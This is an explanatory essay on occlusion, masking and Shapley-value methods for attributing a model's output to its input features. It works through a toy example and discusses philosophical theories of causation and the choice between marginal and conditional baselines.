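# Occlusion, Masking and Omission of Input Features: What a Change in a Model's Output Shows

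## Removing an input feature and measuring the change

Investigators use removal tests to find out which parts of an input a machine-learning model relies on. They run the model on the input, then cover, delete or overwrite one part, run the model again and compare the two outputs. Suppose a model gives a chest X-ray a 0.9 probability of pneumonia, and the probability falls to 0.3 when a grey square hides the lower left lung. This means the original output depended on something in that region. Much of the test's appeal is that it needs no access to the inside of the model. People apply it to images, sentences, tables of patient or loan data, and the documents in a language model's prompt.

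*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces the logic of removing a feature and measuring the change to the method of difference of the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. This method compares two cases that are alike except in one circumstance and attributes the difference in the result to that circumstance. The paper identifies the same principle in 26 published methods for explaining models, many of which look unrelated. There is much less agreement about what the difference shows, and in particular about whether it shows that the removed part causally influenced the output.

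### The choices behind a removal test

For this purpose a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns a number, such as the probability of one class. Most models need a value in every slot of the list, so an investigator can't simply leave a feature out. Something has to go in its place, and that something is the baseline, written $x'$. If $S$ is the set of features that stay, the output after removal is

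$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}),$$

where $\bar S$ stands for all the features outside $S$. With everything in place this is just $f(x)$, and with everything removed it is $f(x')$.

Covert and colleagues define a removal method by three choices, which are how to remove features, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results. Investigators must first decide what to count as a feature. A single pixel makes a poor feature for an image classifier because, as Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, an object stays easy to recognise with one pixel gone. Investigators therefore group pixels into patches, and the size of the patches affects the resulting map. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) compared several sizes on a picture of an elephant, filling the gaps with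 sampled pixels. The coarse maps were not simply averages of the fine ones, and in the maps from the smallest patches it was hard to make sense of which regions counted for the class and which against it. Some properties cannot be divided into patches at all. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the colouring of the whole picture, so the presence or absence of any one patch does not explain the label.

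The baseline is hard to choose. Common ones are zeros, grey pixels, a blurred copy of the image and the feature's average value. Blurring leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains mostly intact, so it may not remove them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that tabular data rarely has a neutral value to use as a baseline. The average can also be a poor baseline. In an example in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), height and weight both score zero for someone of average height and weight, because replacing them with the average changes nothing. An investigator can also average the output over many replacement values, drawn either without regard to the remaining features (a marginal expectation) or according to how likely they are given those features (a conditional expectation).

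The investigator must also choose which output to measure. It may be a probability, its log-odds, a yes-or-no decision, the activity of a unit inside the network, or the loss, which compares the prediction with the true label and so shows whether a feature made the model more correct. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, explained the probability, log-odds and accept-or-reject decision of a single simple model. The explanations differed in which feature mattered most and even in the sign of some effects. This can't happen when an investigator removes one feature at a time from one input and compares the effects on probability and log-odds. All the effects start from the same full output, and log-odds rise whenever probability does, so the order and signs stay the same. Averaging over many inputs or many combinations of features can change them, because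 the same change in probability is a larger change in log-odds near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 is smaller than a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 in probability, but about four times as large in log-odds.

Features can be removed one at a time or in groups. Removing them one at a time takes one extra run of the model per feature. Trying every combination of $n$ features takes $2^n$ runs, which is 16 for four features, about a million for twenty, and too many to run for an image cut into a couple of hundred patches. But Covert and colleagues note that single removals can give near-zero scores to every feature in a correlated group, even when the group as a whole matters a great deal.

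### From grey squares to Shapley values

The practice in its modern form goes back to Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to know whether an image classifier was locating the object in a picture or getting by on the surroundings. Their procedure was to lay a grey square over one part of the image, run the classifier, record the probability of the correct class, shift the square and repeat until it had covered the whole image. Plotting the probability at each position of the square gives a heat map. In the notation above, the score of patch $i$ is

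$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}),$$

with $N$ the full set of features. This is the leave-one-out effect: the output on the full input minus the output with one feature removed. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a later variant with a patch of random pixels instead of a grey one.

One of Zeiler and Fergus's three example pictures shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and with the face hidden and the ball in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball". They concluded that the model localises objects, though three pictures are weak evidence for a general claim about a network with a thousand classes. The pictures also show that the part of an image that most strongly activates units inside a network may not be the part that most affects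 its output, a finding that has held up well. For a photograph of a car, the strongest group of units in a late layer responded most to the lettering on the car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

The method has hardly changed since. The Alan Turing Institute's *Occlusion Sensitivity*, a guide for practitioners, recommends sliding a mask over chest X-rays and crop photographs in this way. It warns that too small a patch can miss an important feature and too large a patch can hide several at once. It also warns that the method misses regions that matter only in combination.

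Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, carried the idea over to language. They trained three networks to judge the sentiment of film reviews, erased one word at a time and measured how much worse the model did on the correct label. Let $L(e)$ be the negative log of the probability that the model gives the correct label for text $e$, and $L_{\neg w}(e)$ the same quantity with word $w$ erased. The importance of $w$ is the average relative change over the set $E$ of texts:

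$$I(w) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \frac{L_{\neg w}(e) - L(e)}{L(e)}.$$

The formula printed in the paper reverses the subtraction in the numerator, which would give useful words negative scores. The version here matches the paper's interpretation of its results. The word "masterpiece" scored highest for the most accurate of the three networks, at 104. Such a high score is partly due to the division by $L(e)$. Halving a probability of 0.99 gives a score of about 69, and halving a probability of 0.5 gives a score of 1, so words in texts that the model already classifies with confidence can get very high scores.

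Scores can also be negative, as low as −1, and negative scores turned out to be useful for finding mistakes. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive verdict, "bonehead" scored −0.82, meaning the model did better without it. Li and colleagues also trained a second system to find the smallest set of words whose removal flips the model's decision.

In one of their experiments, the networks represented words as lists of numbers, called word vectors, from a widely used set called GloVe. One position in the vector dominated the importance scores on almost every task. When they removed that position and retrained the network, a different one became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, accuracy did not drop. Erasure had correctly shown which positions the trained network depended on, but a network could learn to do the task without them.

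LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes features in random groups. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the input as a string of ones, one for each word or image patch present. The procedure switches a random selection of the ones to zero, deletes the corresponding words (or greys out the patches), runs the model on the result, and repeats this some thousands of times. It then fits a simple linear model $g$ to the outputs, choosing the weights that minimise

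$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $z$ is an altered input, $z'$ is its string of ones and zeros, and $D$ is its distance from the original. The factor $\pi_x$ makes inputs close to the original count for more, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly $\pi_x$ falls with distance. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short. Each remaining weight is an attribution, a score meant to measure how much a feature contributed to the output. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no set of weights will fit well, but an investigator can measure how bad the fit is.

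How much closeness should count is a matter of judgement in LIME. The Shapley value replaces that judgement with a rule. The economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among the players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier uses in statistics to make it the best-known attribution method, under the name SHAP. The score of feature $i$ is

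$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) explains the fractions in terms of random orders. If we start from the baseline and put the features back one at a time in a random order, the output changes by some amount when feature $i$ goes in. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average of that change over all orders.

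Lundberg and Lee compared Shapley values with people's intuitions about sharing credit. They told participants about three men who earn money according to the best score any of them gets in a quiz. The men score 5, 4 and 0, so together they earn $5. Without the best man the group would still have earned $4, and removing either of the others would change nothing, so the leave-one-out effects are 1, 0 and 0. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. The participants' division of the money agreed much better with the Shapley values than with the other attribution methods in the study. This is evidence about how people share credit, but it doesn't bear on what happens inside a model.

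The mathematical case for the Shapley value is that only it meets a short list of requirements. These include that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, that features with identical effects get identical scores, and that a feature which never changes $v$ gets zero. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the Shapley value is unique only once $v$ is fixed, and that every way of removing a feature gives a different $v$, with its own Shapley values.

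### A worked example

A model small enough to check by hand shows where these methods part. Let

$$f = \max(a,b) + 2c(1-d),$$

with each feature either 0 or 1. One can think of $f$ as scoring how well a file supports a claim: $a$ and $b$ are two copies of the same report, $c$ is a witness statement, and $d$ is a retraction of that statement. The input is $a = b = c = 1$ and $d = 0$. Both copies and the statement are in the file, there is no retraction, and the output is $1 + 2 = 3$.

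With a baseline of all zeros, removing $a$ alone does not change the output, because $b$ keeps the maximum at 1. The same is true of removing $b$ alone. Removing $c$ lowers the output by 2. Removing $d$ does not change the output, because $d$ is already 0. Adding $a$ raises the output by 1 only when it is added before $b$, which happens in half of the orders, so $a$ and $b$ each have a Shapley value of 0.5. The table also gives the scores for a baseline that differs only in having $d = 1$.

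| Feature | Leave-one-out, all-zero baseline | Shapley, all-zero baseline | Leave-one-out, baseline with d = 1 | Shapley, baseline with d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| c = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| d = 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Redundant features are the first puzzle. Each copy of the report has a leave-one-out effect of 0, yet removing $a$ and $b$ together lowers the output by 1. The Shapley values give each copy 0.5, but no removal changes this model's output by 0.5, because every change is a whole number. LIME can give either score, depending on how it weights the inputs. Covert and colleagues show that an unrestricted linear fit returns the leave-one-out effects if only the full input and the inputs with one feature missing have any weight, so $a$ scores 0. If all combinations have equal weight, $a$ scores 0.5.

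The retraction, $d$, is absent from the input, so with the all-zero baseline it scores zero on both methods. Yet setting $d$ to 1 lowers the output by 2, as much as removing the witness statement does. The output is 3 partly because there is no retraction, but no removal test with this baseline could show that for any model, because replacing a feature already at its baseline value changes nothing. Lundberg and Lee list a zero score for missing features as a desirable property, which they call "missingness".

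Switching to the baseline with $d = 1$ gives $d$ some of the credit, but lowers the Shapley value of $c$ from 2 to 1. This happens although the model, the input, the output and the baseline value of $c$ are unchanged. The total to share out is also unchanged, since $f$ is 0 at both baselines. Choosing a baseline is therefore a problem in itself, and it matters in practice. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examined the Deletion metric, which is commonly used to rank attribution methods by how fast a model's output falls as the highest-scoring pixels are removed. For one standard image classifier, the paper found that any of five methods could come out best, depending on the baseline.

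The scores have a definite meaning under each baseline, so their dependence on the baseline doesn't by itself make them arbitrary. With the all-zero baseline, they divide up the difference in the model's output between this file and an empty one. With $d = 1$, they divide up the difference in output between this file and one that holds only a retraction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore ask researchers to report the baseline along with the scores. The arithmetic doesn't determine which comparison an investigator should make.

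### Causes of an output and causes of an event

The table contains only facts about $f$, which don't bear on whether the claim in the file is true. This is easy to forget when the features have names like "income" or "blood pressure". Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of messages held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has no connection to either subject. The word occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Deleting "Posting" from a message changes the classifier's output, so in that sense the word is a cause of the output, but it did not cause anyone to write about atheism.

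Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, build this distinction into their notation, using one set of symbols for the real properties of a person or object and another for the numbers that go into the algorithm. The two normally agree, but an investigator can set an input to any value without changing the person. The investigator can then describe the effect on the output without a theory of how the person's properties affect each other, knowing only that the inputs determine the output. Sarpong and Commey are more cautious. They hold that most attribution scores describe associations and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Specifying which change is meant resolves part of this disagreement. Predicting the model's new output after someone overwrites the weight in a patient's record takes no assumptions about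 the body. Such assumptions are needed if the patient actually loses weight, because their blood pressure probably changes too.

A narrower and harder question is whether the dependence that a removal test finds between input and output is causal influence within the model. Interventionists, including Janzing and colleagues, say it is, because they take an input's influence to be the difference that setting it makes to the output. Those who start from the data, such as Covert and colleagues, hold that whatever replaces a removed feature must fit the remaining features, given how features occur together. Those who take a mechanistic position require a working path inside the network from the feature to the output. They draw on the philosophical idea of causation as production, in which a connected process brings about the effect. Sceptics hold that attribution scores cannot support any conclusions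 about a model. They can cite a theorem, which Sarpong and Commey recount, that no attribution method meets even a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

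## The case that dependence under removal is causal influence

For an interventionist, a removal test is an unusually clean experiment on the model. A drug trial can't both give a patient the drug and withhold it, so researchers compare groups of patients that may also differ in other ways. With a trained network, an investigator can run the same input twice and change a single number in between. The weights and all other inputs stay the same, and identical inputs always produce identical outputs. Any change in the output must therefore come from the changed number, and not from a confounder, a hidden common cause that makes two things vary together although neither affects the other.

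Whether this makes the feature a cause depends on what causation is. Interventionists draw on theories in which causes make a difference to their effects.

### Dependence and intervention

Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, developed a remark of David Hume's into a theory in which one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. To judge what would have happened, we consider the possible situations that differ least from the actual one. Quantities can depend on each other in the same way. A barometer's reading depends on the air pressure because, for each of many possible pressures, the barometer would have shown the matching reading. Lewis held that dependence between distinct events is enough for causation, but that causation can exist without it. If $d$ would not have happened without $c$, nor $e$ without $d$, then $c$ is a cause of $e$ even if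 something else would have produced $e$ in the absence of $c$. By this standard, a feature is a cause of the output if removing it changes the output, but it may still be a cause if removing it changes nothing.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a more definite meaning to the supposition that something had been different. In Pearl's framework each variable has an equation that fixes its value from its direct causes. The operation $do(X = x)$ deletes the equation for $X$, sets $X$ to $x$ and leaves all the other equations alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses another barometer to show why this differs from observing that $X$ is $x$. Low atmospheric pressure brings storms and also lowers the reading, so anyone who sees a low reading should expect a storm. Forcing the needle down by hand has no bearing on the weather:

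$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low}) \neq P(\text{storm}), \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low})) = P(\text{storm}).$$

According to the philosopher James Woodward, a change counts as an intervention on $X$ with respect to $Y$ only if it alone fixes the value of $X$, affects $Y$ only through $X$, and leaves the other causes of $Y$ as they were. The change also must not result from something that affects $Y$ by another route. These conditions exclude placebo effects, for example, where handing out a pill may help patients by raising their hopes even if the drug in it does nothing.

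Overwriting an input easily meets most of these conditions. The condition about where the change comes from is less obviously met, because investigators often choose which patch to cover by looking at the picture, and the rest of the picture also affects the output. But the rest of the picture is the same in both runs, so it can't explain a difference between them.

In this framework the causal effect on $Y$ of having $X$ at $x$ and not at $x'$, in background circumstances $B$, is

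$$Y_{do(x),\,B} - Y_{do(x'),\,B}.$$

If $Y$ is the model's output, $x$ the feature's actual value, $x'$ its baseline and $B$ the values of the other features, this is exactly the leave-one-out effect. An interventionist therefore regards the leave-one-out effect as the causal effect itself, which the investigator has measured directly, rather than as evidence of some further causal effect.

The argument is sound if $X$ is the pixel values in the patch, but weaker if $X$ is something a person would name, such as whether a dog's face is visible. A grey square hides the face, but it also adds four straight edges and a flat grey area. The network may respond to those, in which case the square also affects the output by a second route, as the placebo does. The interventionist can therefore be certain that the pixel values made a difference, but needs further evidence to say that the face did.

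### Actual causes

The two copies of a report in the worked example above are a difficulty for any theory based on simple dependence, since removing either copy changes nothing. Joseph Halpern and Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" that allows several features to be a cause together. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use the version known as the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. Let $X = x$ stand for one or more variables with their actual values, and let $\varphi$ be the effect, such as "the output is 3". Then $X = x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ under three conditions:

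- AC1: $X = x$ and $\varphi$ are both true in the actual case.
- AC2: There are other values $x'$, and a possibly empty set $W$ of other variables, such that $\varphi$ would be false if $X$ were $x'$ and the variables in $W$ kept their actual values.
- AC3: $X$ is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC2.

With $W$ empty, AC2 is the "but-for" test, which is met when the effect would not have occurred without the cause. The set $W$ matters when variables act on each other, for instance when one cause switches off a backup. The input slots of a model don't act on each other, so holding some of them at their actual values makes no difference. For removal tests, the definition therefore picks out the smallest sets of features whose change would change the output.

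In the example, $f = \max(a,b) + 2c(1-d)$ gave 3 for the input $a = b = c = 1$ and $d = 0$. Setting $c$, the witness statement, to 0 or $d$, the retraction, to 1 lowers the output to 1, so $c = 1$ and $d = 0$ are each a cause of the output being 3. Setting only $a$ or only $b$ to 0 leaves the output at 3, so neither $a = 1$ nor $b = 1$ is a cause by itself. Together they are a cause, because setting both to 0 lowers the output to 2 and changing one copy is not enough. The pair $a = 1$ and $c = 1$ fails AC3, since changing $c$ alone lowers the output.

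According to the definition, each redundant copy is part of a cause and neither is a cause by itself. This describes the copies better than either score in the earlier table. Their leave-one-out effects of 0 are correct measurements but suggest that the copies played no part. Their Shapley values of 0.5 suggest that each made its own contribution.

The value $d = 0$ scores zero with the all-zero baseline but still counts as a cause, because AC2 requires only that some alternative value would have changed the output. A removal test tries just one alternative. If the output changes, the test shows that the original value is a cause, whichever baseline the investigator used, but an unchanged output doesn't rule this out, because another value might have changed it.

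The verdicts also depend on how we state the effect. Suppose a reader of the file accepts the claim whenever the score is at least 2, and we ask what caused the score to be at least 2. The copies helped to make the score 3, but they are not part of any cause of its being at least 2, because the score is 2 without them.

### From causes to explanations

An actual cause is something whose change would have undone the effect, even if it was not enough to bring the effect about. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, describes a case in which Billy promises to throw a rock at a bottle if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. Suzy scratches, Billy throws and the bottle breaks. The breaking depends on the scratching, but only because of the promise, and in almost any other circumstances scratching her nose would not break a bottle. Woodward argues that people find causal claims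 like "the scratching caused the breaking" defective or at least odd. When judging a causal claim, they care more about whether the cause would still produce the effect in other circumstances than about whether the effect would still fail to occur without the cause.

Leave-one-out tests on one input don't show how adding the same feature to another input would change the output. In the worked example, removing the witness statement lowers the output by 2, but adding such a statement to another file raises the output by 2 only if that file contains no retraction.

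Chockler and Halpern's definition of an explanation therefore adds a requirement of sufficiency. The definition is relative to a set $K$ of contexts, the situations that the person asking considers possible. Roughly, $X = x$ explains $\varphi$ if three conditions hold. First, setting $X$ to $x$ makes $\varphi$ true in every context in $K$. Second, in every context in $K$ where $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both hold (and there must be at least one), some element of $X = x$ is part of an actual cause of $\varphi$. Third, no smaller set would do. Few sets of pixels guarantee a label in every possible image, so Chockler and Halpern also define partial explanations, which have one probability that the causal requirement holds and another that the sufficiency requirement does.

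If $K$ contains all 16 possible files in the worked example, the output of 3 has two explanations. One is $a = 1$, $c = 1$ and $d = 0$, and the other is $b = 1$, $c = 1$ and $d = 0$. Each guarantees an output of 3 whatever the value of the remaining feature, but dropping any of its conditions removes that guarantee. The two copies, $a$ and $b$, belong to separate explanations, although they had to be taken together as a cause.

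Chockler and Halpern apply this to images by treating a classifier as a causal model of depth two. Outside factors determine the pixels, and the pixels determine the output through a single equation that represents the whole network, however many layers it has. They assume that no pixel affects another and that any combination of pixel values can occur. They prove that if at least one image would get a different label, any minimal set of pixels that guarantees the label also satisfies the causal requirement, so an investigator only has to look for sufficiency and minimality.

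One image can have several explanations in this sense. A picture may count as a cat because of the ears and nose, the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur, with each group enough for the label by itself. Chockler and Halpern accept all three as explanations. They took the depth-two model from Mothilal and colleagues, who used a similar definition in 2021 to evaluate attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP. But under that earlier definition, only the three groups together explain the label.

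An election with three voters, A, B and C, shows where the definitions differ. Each voter either votes for a candidate or abstains, and one vote is enough to win. For Chockler and Halpern, A's vote explains the victory because it guarantees the result and is at least part of a cause in every case where A votes. If A and C vote and B abstains, for example, the cause is A's and C's votes together, because both would have to change for the candidate to lose.

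Mothilal and colleagues require an explanation to contain a whole cause. A's vote alone does not contain the pair, so it does not qualify. Since all three might have voted, only the three votes together qualify. A classifier that outputs 1 whenever any of three pixels is on has the same structure.

Chockler and Halpern object that this result does not match our intuition, and as an answer to "why did the candidate win?" it does seem to include too much. But the larger set is useful to someone who wants to reverse the election, because they have to change every vote cast for the candidate. Knowing that A's vote was sufficient doesn't help them do that. A developer trying to stop a classifier from relying on a hospital's logo is in the same position if the logo appears in two corners of the image. Finding one sufficient patch shows that the classifier can get the label from the logo, but the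 developer has to cover both patches to prevent that.

### Computing explanations by masking

Checking the definition exactly would require testing vast numbers of pixel sets against vast numbers of images. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) presents ReX, a tool that approximates this check with removal tests. In these tests, each pixel has either its original value or a masking value chosen in advance. An explanation is then a minimal set of pixels for which the model gives the original label when all other pixels are masked.

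Finding even such a set exactly is intractable, so ReX works in stages. It cuts the image at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier on every combination of them. A rectangle that produces the original label by itself scores 1, and two rectangles that produce it only together score a half each. ReX then divides the promising rectangles and repeats the test. If a rectangle needs a partner to produce the label, ReX leaves the partner unmasked while dividing that rectangle. It repeats this process from several random starting cuts and averages the scores. Finally, it starts from a fully masked image and restores pixels in order of score until the original label returns. The number of classifier runs grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

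The sets it finds are small, averaging between 3% and 5% of the image in the experiments. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the area around the rear tyre was enough for the label "bus". An explanation based on the front tyre also needed a small part of the rear one.

Because of the approximation, ReX may return a set that is larger than necessary, and its ranking of pixels depends on the random cuts, which is why it averages over many of them. More importantly, ReX tests sufficiency against only one background, the mask, while Chockler and Halpern's full definition requires the chosen pixels to produce the label across a whole range of images. The rear tyre gives "bus" when everything else has the masking value, but this doesn't show that the same tyre would give "bus" in a picture of a garage.

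The claim that a set of pixels is necessary is limited in the same way. When the rest of the image is masked, removing any pixel from a truly minimal set changes the label. But in the original photograph, covering the entire set can leave the label unchanged if a second explanation is still visible. Chockler and colleagues argue that how quickly a classifier's confidence falls as high-ranked pixels are removed is a poor measure of an explanation's quality, and images with several explanations give a reason to agree.

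Two-position switches also miss some causes. In the worked example with the all-zero baseline, restoring $a$ and $c$ is enough to bring the output back to 3, and so is restoring $b$ and $c$. The full definition included $d = 0$ in both explanations, but here the retraction is left out of both because its actual value and its masking value are both 0.

Researchers who assume that pixels don't affect each other have differed over whether this is true. Chockler and Halpern wrote in 2024 that there may well be causal connections between pixels and that good explanations would have to take them into account. Chockler and colleagues defend independence as accurate, not just convenient. They point out that covering part of a picture leaves the other pixels unchanged, just as an object blocking the view of a bus does not alter the part still visible. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated because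 the same scene produced them, not because they affect each other. This seems right for the array of numbers that the classifier receives. But a change in the scene, such as a lamp going out, would alter many pixels at once, and masking one patch does not imitate that.

### Rather than what?

Under AC2, "$c = 1$ is a cause of the output" is a complete claim, because it requires only that some alternative value would have made a difference. But the formula for a causal effect contains two values, $x$ and $x'$, so the amount of influence a feature has on the output is undefined until both are specified.

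People overlook this partly because "removal" sounds like a single act, although it covers every choice of baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulability reports a similar complaint about causal claims in general. If changing a supposed cause in different ways would give different results, a claim about its effect is ambiguous until someone specifies the change.

Contrastivists reply that causal claims have always been like this. Schaffer, the view's best-known defender, argued in 2005 that causation relates four things rather than two, in the form "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*", where C* and E* are sets of alternatives to the actual cause and effect. Weber and De Bal report that he meant the proposal to help with five paradoxes about causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives examples that make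 the view attractive. Paul's smoking one pack a day rather than none caused his lung cancer, but his smoking one pack rather than two did not. If a shop catches every thief, Susan's stealing a bicycle rather than buying it caused her arrest, but her stealing the bicycle rather than a canoe made no difference.

Removal tests fit this contrastive form well. When Zeiler and Fergus covered a Pomeranian's face with a grey square, they observed that the face, rather than the square, caused the label "Pomeranian" rather than "tennis ball". Pasting in the face of another breed would have tested a different claim. The contrastivist can also accept Sundararajan and Najmi's point that every way of removing a feature yields its own Shapley values. Each way tests a different contrast, so there is no reason to expect the values to agree.

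An effect measured against a set of alternatives is harder to interpret than one measured against a single alternative. Suppose replacing a patch with content from other images lowers a probability by 0.2 on average. Every replacement might lower it by 0.2, or one in four might lower it by 0.8 while the rest do nothing. In the second case, the patch made a large difference relative to some alternatives and none relative to the others, so the average doesn't describe its effect relative to either group.

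A talk, *Contrastive Causation* (2015), argues that, except in the simplest cases, contrasts resolve the paradoxes only with an account of which contrasts are admissible. It argues that the context of a causal claim determines which are admissible, and that once the context is clear, the contrasts are redundant. Céspedes and Baumann (2022), in *Contextual causal dependence and causal contrastivism*, also use context, but to defend contrastivism. They hold that their view of context is also compatible with the ordinary view that causation is a two-place relation.

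The redundancy objection matters little here, because an investigator has to enter some replacement value whichever theory is right. The demand for an account of which contrasts are admissible is more serious. Stating the baseline makes a claim about influence definite but not necessarily useful. Someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns nothing useful from hearing that the model would also have refused a person with no income, because they want to know whether £35,000 would have been enough.

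Interventionists disagree about which changes to a variable to allow. Pearl's operator can set a variable to any value, regardless of how the change might come about. A stricter conception, which the entry on manipulability also describes, requires a coherent account of the change and its consequences. A variable with the values "lizard", "kitten" and "raven" fails this test, because nobody has any idea what it would be to change a raven into a kitten. Some statisticians object on the same grounds to claims about the effects of race and gender. This difficulty disappears for a model's inputs, since anyone can replace "raven" with "kitten" in a table and run the model again. But if the next column still gives a wingspan, the row now describes a kitten with a wingspan, and the interventionist has to explain why the model's output for such an animal is worth knowing.

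## The case that removal must respect how features occur together

Impossible combinations of features are common when investigators overwrite one feature and leave the others alone. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data. If a person's marital status stays at "never married" while their relationship value is replaced with one from another person's row, the result may be a husband who has never married. The model still returns a number for him, although its training data contained nobody like him.

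Those who start from the data, such as Covert and colleagues, think that removing a feature means no longer knowing its value, and that treating removal as overwriting is a mistake. Someone who knows that a person has never married will not guess that the relationship column contains "husband". Likewise, they think an investigator should fill the gap with values that are likely given the remaining features.

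### Two ways to fill the gap

The disagreement is about $v(S)$, the model's output when only the features in $S$ stay in place. The two main candidates are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Here $x_S$ denotes the input's own values for the kept features, and $X_{\bar S}$ denotes values drawn from the data for the removed features. The marginal version draws these values from any row, while the conditional version draws them only from rows that match the input on every feature in $S$. With the conditional version, a person who has never married gets a relationship status from someone else who has never married.

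The two versions give the same Shapley values if the features are independent of each other, and generally give different ones otherwise. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of possible inputs in which real data lie.

### A copied feature

Janzing and colleagues give an example in which the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so its output does not depend on $x_2$. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input $(1,1)$ the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

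| Features kept | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when $x_2$ is the one feature kept. The marginal version then draws $x_1$ from any row, and the output averages 0.5. The conditional version draws it only from rows with $x_2 = 1$, where $x_1$ is always 1. With two features there are two orders in which to add them, so the Shapley value of $x_2$ is

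$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\bigr].$$

The score for $x_2$ is 0 with the marginal method and 0.25 with the conditional one. The rest of the 0.5 goes to $x_1$, which scores 0.5 with the marginal method and 0.25 with the conditional one. The conditional method therefore gives half the credit to $x_2$, a feature the model never uses.

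This is consistent with the rule that a feature which never changes $v$ gets zero, because keeping $x_2$ changes the conditional $v$ even though changing $x_2$ never changes $f$. The effect also occurs when the two features are correlated but not identical. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, considers a linear model with two features scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. If the model is $\beta x_1$ and the features have correlation $\rho$, the conditional method gives the unused feature a score of $\tfrac12\rho\beta x_2$.

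If we remove only $x_1$ and fill it in from $x_2$, we get back exactly the value we removed. Both conditional leave-one-out effects are therefore 0, even though $x_1$ determines the output. The marginal leave-one-out effects are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

### The model's formula or the information in its inputs

Janzing and colleagues conclude that only the marginal version is an intervention on the model. Since input slots don't act on each other, setting some of them leaves the distribution of the rest unchanged. In Pearl's notation, with $Y$ as the model's output,

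$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

and the right-hand side is the marginal $v$. The removed features still vary together as they do in the data. The intervention breaks only their link to the features that stay.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation and used the marginal expectation as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectation is the right quantity, and that researchers who worked on better estimates of the conditional expectation were estimating the wrong one.

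They also ran experiments on linear models, where they took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. The marginal scores came closer to this standard, as they had to, because the marginal Shapley value for a linear model is exactly that product. The experiments therefore can't show which standard is right.

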